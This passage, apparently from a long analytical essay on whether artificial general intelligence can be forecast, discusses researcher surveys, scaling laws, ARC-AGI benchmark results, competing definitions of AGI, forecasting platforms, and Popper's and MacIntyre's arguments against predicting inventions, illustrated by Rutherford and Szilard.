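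Many AI researchers shared these doubts in early 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report identified gaps in current AI that include long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and the structured memory of past events that people have. The accompanying survey had 475 respondents, and 76% of those who answered the question about AGI thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it.

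How much weight the 76% deserves depends on who the respondents were. According to AAAI (2025), 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, about 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. They also chose which topics to answer on, so the 76% may describe only those who chose AGI. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's view.

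Someone can also think that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI within ten years, because researchers will add what is missing. It is also unclear what counted as a "current approach". Some respondents may have meant to include reinforcement learning, which existed in 2025 and has since received much more effort from companies, while others may have meant to leave it out. The survey is good evidence that confidence in scaling was a minority view among the researchers who answered, but it can't show whether they were right.

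### The case for prosaic AGI

When Christiano introduced the term "prosaic AGI" in 2016, he claimed only that existing techniques might suffice. The case for this has grown stronger since, mainly because the same few techniques have kept working on new problems. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this is the usual pattern in AI. Researchers build their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs, and general methods that use more computing power later outperform those programs.

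For language models there is a rough counterpart to the rocket equation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted their results to the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents α and β were both close to 0.3. Halving the term that shrinks as N grows therefore takes a network roughly ten times as large, and halving the term that shrinks as D grows takes roughly ten times as much text. The formula lets developers predict how well a model will do at its training task before they build it.

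The scaling formula gives only a model's error in predicting text, whereas Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the quantity that a moon flight needs. Nobody has an equation that relates that error to the ability to plan a project or discover a drug, so the formula does not show how much scaling AGI would need, or whether any amount would be enough. Supporters of scaling have to rely on observation for that step. As models became better at prediction, they also became better at translation, programming and mathematics, although their developers had not built a separate system for each. Such broad improvement, which Deep Blue never showed, makes a shared mechanism more likely.

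Supporters also have answers to the named barriers. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows, so poor data efficiency makes training expensive but doesn't make the finished system less capable. That answer works for subjects where data are plentiful, such as programming, but is weaker where each trial takes months or few examples exist. In place of continual learning, a model can keep written notes or work with a very long record of what it has done. It is still unclear whether notes can replace the kind of learning that makes an employee better after a year in the job.

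LeCun's examples have not always held up. In a January 2022 interview, he said everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what would happen to the object. One can reply that a correct sentence about a table is not the same as knowing how to handle one, and robots do lag well behind chatbots, but that is a claim about physical skill rather than about what text can teach. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied systems holds that common sense comes only from interaction, yet it describes a body as "not strictly necessary" for learning cause and effect.

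### The ARC-AGI results

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test to measure the ability to acquire new skills, which he thought scaling lacked. He distinguished this ability from skill at a particular task, and argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough data or hand-written rules. A high score may therefore reflect the developers' preparation more than the machine's ability. His test used puzzles that the system had not seen and that relied only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

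In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed space with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every cell must be right. ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle.

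Enlarging language models did little by itself to raise scores on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a much larger effort, scored only 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which had seen some of the public practice puzzles in training, reached 75.7%. The main change was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the model produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. Chollet was right that larger models trained on more text would not be enough, but the improvement came from neural networks and reinforcement learning, the two techniques that Christiano had in mind for prosaic AGI.

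Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in the same way. Its designers reported in a May 2025 paper that o3 scored 3.0%. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, reported that the best entry in a public competition had reached 24% by the end of that year, at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 that November.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by acting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The designers took the second-best of ten first-time players as the human standard for each game, and a machine's score on a level is

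(human actions / machine actions)^2,

up to a maximum of 1. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. The designers planned to stop a machine once it had used five times the human number of actions, and under that rule any level it finishes earns at least 4%. The scores of less than 1% at launch therefore mean that models were failing most levels outright, not that they were finishing them slowly.

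| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Standard |
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
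| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry over between moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its reasoning. The list of results does not separate the two harnesses, so the November figures are not comparable with 62.7%.

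Even people who expected progress were surprised by its speed. In July the commentator Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that it was strange that a model able to tackle open problems in mathematics solved fewer than one in ten games that most people find manageable. He added that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. A model using the Provider Adapter did so within two months.

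### What a high score shows

For a while, models scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3. When GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, it was still below 8% on ARC-AGI-3, and in November a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 scores were a poor guide to how these models would do in an unfamiliar game, and treating them as a measure of general problem-solving would have been a small case of the first-step fallacy. However, the leading companies then closed most of the gap in a few months with models of the same broad kind, so for them the low ARC-AGI-3 scores were not the limit of this approach.

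Preparation by people can also produce a high score. ARC Prize and researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness written by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on a game the harness was not written for. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no knowledge of any game. It lets a model keep its reasoning between moves, as people do, so on this point it arguably makes the comparison with human players fairer.

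ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model at six reasoning settings. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that Astra could work out the rules of almost every game but often lost track when it had to decide what to write down. That sort of memory lasts for a single game. The test does not show whether a model that has played a hundred games plays the next one better, so it barely addresses the objection about continual learning.

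The replays bear more directly on LeCun's and Marcus's arguments. Astra described the games in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they affected each other and what moves to make in what order. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote programs to find routes through a maze and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize calls these descriptions symbolic world models. If that is right, a system that grew out of a language model now builds both symbols and world models, which critics said such systems lacked. Marcus could fairly answer that it succeeds because it uses symbols, as he had recommended. But nobody built the symbols in by hand, which counts against the view that language models are the wrong place to start.

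It is less clear how far the ability extends. Companies released the high-scoring models after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so they could have trained them on similar games without seeing the actual ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model. Ning thought this fitted training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's designers, replied that one odd result might be a lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, which Ning accepted. Both explanations fit the evidence, and only results from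 more kinds of unfamiliar task could show which is right.

Mitchell warns that researchers name benchmarks after the abilities they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", and that readers then take a high score as proof of the ability. A test with "AGI" in its name encourages the same mistake. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the world, and says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

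### Whether the sceptics set their criteria in advance

Papert asked Dreyfus how much progress would count as a refutation, and the question applies to the present sceptics too. Chollet fares fairly well on it. He published a definition and a test, and the foundation stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not make up that excuse after losing. Its staff also wrongly predicted that machines would keep needing far more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player, which was used for scoring at launch, but the result still contradicts the prediction.

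However, if sceptics always treat passing these tests as necessary for AGI and never as sufficient, no result can show them to be wrong, because a low score counts against AGI and a high score only leads to a new test. Chollet's stopping rule is that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. The rule is clear in principle, but it has no deadline and depends on how hard the designers look for such tasks. Sceptics could meet Papert's challenge more directly by saying, before each test, how much a high score would raise their estimate of the chance that the current approach leads to AGI.

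Marcus has done something close to this. In December 2024 he bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, producing a book of Pulitzer quality and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. The best models now have a simple version of that ability, which ARC-AGI-3 tests, but commercial games are far larger and less tidy.

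## Whether AGI is defined well enough to forecast

Marcus and Brundage could bet on the progress of AI without agreeing on what AGI is because they listed ten tasks. Most forecasts of AGI come with no such list, and some critics think this makes them worthless. Their objection is about the end point of the forecast, not the starting point. They argue that a forecast needs conditions under which it comes true, and that AGI has no agreed definition. If the argument works, "AGI by 2035" can never turn out true or false, so nobody can forecast it.

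People disagree about how to define AGI, but that does not show that AGI cannot be forecast. They can disagree about which definition is best even if each candidate is clear enough to use in a forecast. To rule out forecasting altogether, a critic has to show that no usable definition exists, which is a much stronger claim.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

The term "AGI" is both ambiguous and vague. A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings, like "bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river. It is vague if a single meaning has no sharp boundary, like "tall", since no particular height separates tall people from the rest.

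*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts definitions of AGI by two choices. The first is whether the system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks are anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. That gives eight possible meanings. A forecaster can say which meaning they intend and give a separate probability for each one that matters. Averaging forecast dates across the meanings doesn't help, because an average over eight different events is not a forecast of any of them.

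Vagueness remains after someone has picked a definition. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". A forecaster who adopts this still has to decide whether "most" means 51% or 95%, and whether to count hours, wages or job titles. They can draw an arbitrary line, as the law does when it makes people adults at eighteen, or they can give one probability for a strict reading and another for a lenient one. Any system that meets the strict reading also meets the lenient one, so for any date t and any reading in between,

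P(strict by t) ≤ P(AGI by t) ≤ P(lenient by t).

A forecast for 2035 is still useful if the probability ranges only from 20% to 35% depending on how AGI is defined. If it ranges from 5% to 95%, the critics are right that "AGI by 2035" conveys almost nothing until someone specifies a definition.

Forecasters can also leave the borderline cases to a judge. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, does this for its question about "weakly general" AI, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. This guarantees an answer, but forecasters are then partly predicting how three people will vote.

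### The critics of the term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the term "AGI" mainly serves the people who use it. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they argue that companies define it to suit their own finances. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the test for AGI at $100 billion in profit.

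This is a good reason to distrust an executive who gives a date for AGI without defining it, particularly while raising money. But some definitions can support a forecast. The one in the leaked agreement can, since accountants could tell whether a system had earned $100 billion. Hanna and Bender also write that the term "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it lacks a precise meaning, since on an undemanding definition the technology might already exist. Anyone who rejects forecasts of near-term AGI because the term is undefined also has to give up confident claims that AGI is remote.

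People may never agree on how to define AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent speakers will always dispute certain concepts, such as art, because the words praise as well as describe. If "intelligence" is like this, more evidence about what AI can do will not produce agreement on what to call it. Aguilera Briones recommends what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, replacing a defective everyday concept with a precise one made for a purpose. That is enough for forecasting, which requires a stated definition but not one that everyone accepts.

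Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general". They argue that people evolved to do the tasks they needed to survive, and seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since computers play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and their table lists seven that fail. In their view, "matching a well-educated adult" is inconsistent because adults are not general. Achieving goals in every computable environment is not feasible because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning method works best on every problem. The table lists OpenAI's wording twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

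Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited amounts of these. Forecasters can ignore most of this dispute, because a target can be clear even if its name is misleading. Only the complaint about assessment matters to them, and it also applies to the proposed replacement, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that they do and can also do useful things that they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, which testers can measure. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important and how quickly a system must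 learn them.

### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the term measurable. Its 33 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, so people with very different views of current AI can agree on a target. The paper counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". It divides thinking into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests relate. Each ability is worth ten points, and the tasks are adapted from tests for people.

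| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A total of 100% counts as AGI. A straight line through the two totals would reach it early in 2029, but the line is a poor guide because some points are harder to gain than others. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is the ability critics mean when they complain about continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, so a model could reach 90% with no such memory, and it might then be close to AGI or many years away.

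Even so, the definition is precise enough to forecast. Anyone can try the tasks on a new model by hand, and any disagreement about the result would be about particular tasks rather than the meaning of intelligence. The score does not measure economic impact. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and say that the score does not directly predict automation.

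### How wording moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey asked when two milestones would be feasible, regardless of whether employers would adopt the technology. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" when machines can do the same for every occupation. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation.

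These dates contradict each other on any ordinary reading. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should be at least as likely by any given date. The respondents put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific occupations may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have ignored the instructions and thought about adoption.

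The gap remained in the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation, 56 years apart. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and the response rate was 10%. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the sample was drawn from. The answers also predate most of the models discussed in the previous section.

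A better definition would not remove all of these effects. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed probabilities of high-level machine intelligence and asked for the years, and gave others fixed years and asked for the probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition, but the 50% date was 17 years away for those who supplied years and 34 for those who supplied probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts can also shift the result by how they fit a curve to each response and how they combine the curves.

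Any single date from these surveys is therefore a weak guide to when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Changes between rounds are more informative because the definition has stayed the same. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so researchers came to expect it sooner.

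Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game from limited play. Its harder question, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, requires a two-hour conversation with images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer expert questions, write code and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the weak question and October 2032 for the harder one.

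The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a more demanding standard. AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
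|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four modest tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
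| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Wording does not explain the whole 70-year range, since different people answered at different times. The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. If the two medians are treated as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

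The 80% was also an answer to an indirect question, whether most panel members would agree that AGI exists. The difference matters because the institute had to correct an earlier result from the same panel, which it had first presented as an ordinary probability. According to the correction, an update under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. Someone could expect that and still be certain that the rapid scenario would not occur.

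### Whether AGI has already arrived

In 2026 the dispute over definitions spread from when AGI would arrive to whether it already had. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had. R&D World reported that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there". That figure means little without a scale, and it is neither a probability nor a date. Marcus thinks AGI may be the wrong goal for now.

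Huang and Marcus could agree about everything today's agents can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. A forecaster could not have settled that disagreement in advance, but could have estimated separately how likely agents were to build Huang's app and how likely they were to build a second Nvidia.

Aguilera Briones tested a stronger claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, or the efficiency of learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Models have since done far better on the ARC-AGI tests, so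 the result for learning new skills should be rechecked. New evidence can therefore still change whether current systems count as AGI under a given definition, even if it cannot settle which definition to use.

Disagreement among respondents to an October 2026 survey is harder to attribute to ambiguity. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Just over half said it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

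Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* treats the belief that AGI already exists as a sign of continuing disagreement over its definition. But all the respondents had the same definition, so they must have disagreed about either what it covers or what current systems can do. The definition's phrases "wide range" and "well-trained" are vague enough for people to disagree about what it covers. The sample is small, and even if it were random, the 22.3% who thought AGI already exists would have a margin of error of about eight points. Still, a sizeable minority thought a one-sentence definition already applied while most did not, so forecasts that use such definitions need a list of tests or a judge.

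### Forecasting milestones instead

Forecasters can avoid the word "AGI" and predict things that people can observe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) does this for AI research. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. It also cites Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% over six months in 2026. Anthropic measured this itself, and outsiders can dispute what counts as high-level supervision, but they don't have to agree on a definition of intelligence first.

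Defining AGI by a test answers the argument that AGI cannot be forecast because it has no definition. But a system can pass a test without doing any of the things that make AGI matter to people, such as replacing most workers or escaping human control. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might satisfy even the harder Metaculus question. Traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%, but few took part and they bet play money, so the figure is weak evidence.

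The price appears in the arithmetic. If M is the milestone and C is the consequence that matters, then for any date

P(C) = P(M) × P(C given M) + P(not M) × P(C given not M).

Suppose someone gives a milestone a 70% chance of being met by 2030, and thinks the consequence has a 40% chance of happening by then if the milestone is met and a 5% chance otherwise. The consequence then has about a 30% chance overall. Defining the milestone precisely makes the 70% easier to estimate, but not the 40%, which depends on how AI works outside the test and on what companies and governments do with it. A sceptic can accept the milestone forecast and still object that nobody knows the 40%. That objection is more reasonable than saying that AGI has no definition, and evidence about how AI is used can help to answer it.

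A milestone can also arrive late or never because nobody tries to reach it. In October 2025, forecasters answering the weak Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), expected it to resolve in October 2027. Nine months later they expected August 2028. They may have become less optimistic about AI, but companies also have little reason to test their systems on an old exam and an old Atari game under the question's restrictions. The AI Impacts researchers avoid this problem by counting a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of choosing to. However, nobody can check the result directly if no laboratory chooses to.

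Milestones closer to the consequences reduce the uncertainty in P(C given M), but they can have other flaws. The $100 billion profit test measures a real economic effect, but a very popular product of limited ability could pass it. Large effects could also come from systems that never meet a broad definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that people are extremely useful without being general, and that AI could be too. A government preparing for job losses would therefore learn more from separate forecasts for drivers, programmers and surgeons than from a date for AGI, because driving and programming could be automated long before any system can do a surgeon's work.

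## Whether an invention can be forecast before it is understood

A forecast of AGI needs grounds, as well as a definition precise enough to check it against once its date has passed. According to premise 2 of the sceptics' argument, there are no such grounds, because nobody yet knows where to start or which route to take. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued for the same view of inventions in general. If they are right, the obstacle is logical, and no amount of data about AI could remove it.

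### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that laws of history allow people to predict where society is going. His main example was Marxism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that such predictions are impossible.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
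2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Step 1 is hard to deny. Step 3 follows only for the parts of history that new knowledge affects, as Popper acknowledged. He allowed that economists, for instance, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The arrival of AGI does depend on new knowledge, so the argument about AGI depends on whether step 2 is true. Popper's short defence of step 2 was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future theory in full would already know it.

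Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this makes step 2 true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know an answer that they don't know. This doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, just as Popper's definition doesn't show that any unforeseeable discoveries lie ahead. Past surprises make such discoveries very likely, but that inference is itself a prediction about the growth of knowledge, which step 2 rules out.

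Popper also had a longer proof, about a scientist or a calculating machine that tries to predict its own results. Neither can have the results before doing the work that produces them, and the same is true of a whole community of scientists. This is a better argument, but it concerns what the results will be, not when they will arrive. Someone who multiplies two twelve-digit numbers by hand cannot know the answer until they finish, but they may know that they will finish by lunchtime, because they have a procedure and have used it before. The sceptic still has a practical objection, though not a logical one, because AI researchers have no such procedure for AGI.

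### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre turned Popper's point into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because predicting it requires saying what it is, which is already inventing it.

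The forecaster has to describe the invention, but he can say what it does without describing its parts. He could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. That prediction leaves all the inventing to be done. Mises Wire mentions the people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. Even a description of the parts often leaves much of the inventing to be done. A Stone Age carpenter who had heard all about hubs and axles would still have had to make an axle round enough to turn.

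MacIntyre's argument therefore applies to one kind of forecast and not to another. A forecast of content gives the probability that the invention will have a certain design. A forecast of arrival gives

P(by date t, someone builds something that meets description F).

This probability covers every design that would meet the description, including those nobody has thought of. The definitions of AGI in the previous section all describe what a system can do, so any of them can serve as F.

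MacIntyre's argument would also prove too much. Someone who predicts that nobody will invent the wheel within ten years has to say what a wheel is, just as someone who predicts its invention does. If the argument ruled out forecasts that AGI will come soon, it would also rule out Floridi's forecast that it will never come.

Some of what Popper and MacIntyre say still holds after this distinction is made. Nobody can forecast an invention that nobody can describe even by its function, and such an invention might speed up or delay the ones on a forecaster's list. We also learn little about how a machine works or might fail from a description of what it can do, which matters for premise 3. And some things can be described but never built, such as perpetual motion machines. AGI is not one of them, because human brains already do what its description requires. Deutsch thinks we lack a theory of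 creativity, but he can describe even that theory by what it would explain.

Premise 2 is therefore not true by logic alone, but it might still be true in practice if people without a design have forecast no better than chance.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The next day's *Times*, quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". A cable from London in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had disposed of any such hope. Nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. The remark is now a standard example of an eminent expert dismissing something that was about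 to happen.

Rutherford, however, was talking about a particular method. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used millions of times more energy than the splits released. No power station has ever worked this way. *Advent calendar #23* calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in that context, and in another reported version Rutherford limited it to the means and knowledge then available.

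Rutherford may not have been giving his honest opinion either. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect because he feared it could lead to a weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that he understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared its release. But *The Power of the Atom* reports that he had already told an interviewer in 1923 that he doubted people could tame the atom, so at least some of his doubt was probably real. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a sincere forecast and so is not evidence of how well experts forecast.

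Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was in London when he read a report of the talk, and it annoyed him. While crossing a street in Bloomsbury, he thought of a way Rutherford could be wrong. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to 12 September, the day the report appeared, while the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* notes that nobody knows exactly where it happened.

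His idea was to use neutrons. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, but a neutron has no charge and can get in. Suppose some element gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. Those two set off two more reactions, which set off four, and after g generations there are

2^g

reactions. The eightieth generation alone would involve about 10^24 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, points out that Szilard had this idea five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that made it work.

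Szilard did not know of any element that behaved in this way, and he later recalled that he had not seen how to find one. He is a real counterpart to MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster, except that he described the crucial ingredient by what it would do and could not identify it. His attempts to identify it were mostly wrong. His 1934 patent application proposed beryllium, but the reaction in which beryllium turns one neutron into two absorbs energy instead of releasing it. Other parts of the scheme relied on particles made of several neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. A physicist who read the application in 1934 would have had good reason to doubt it.

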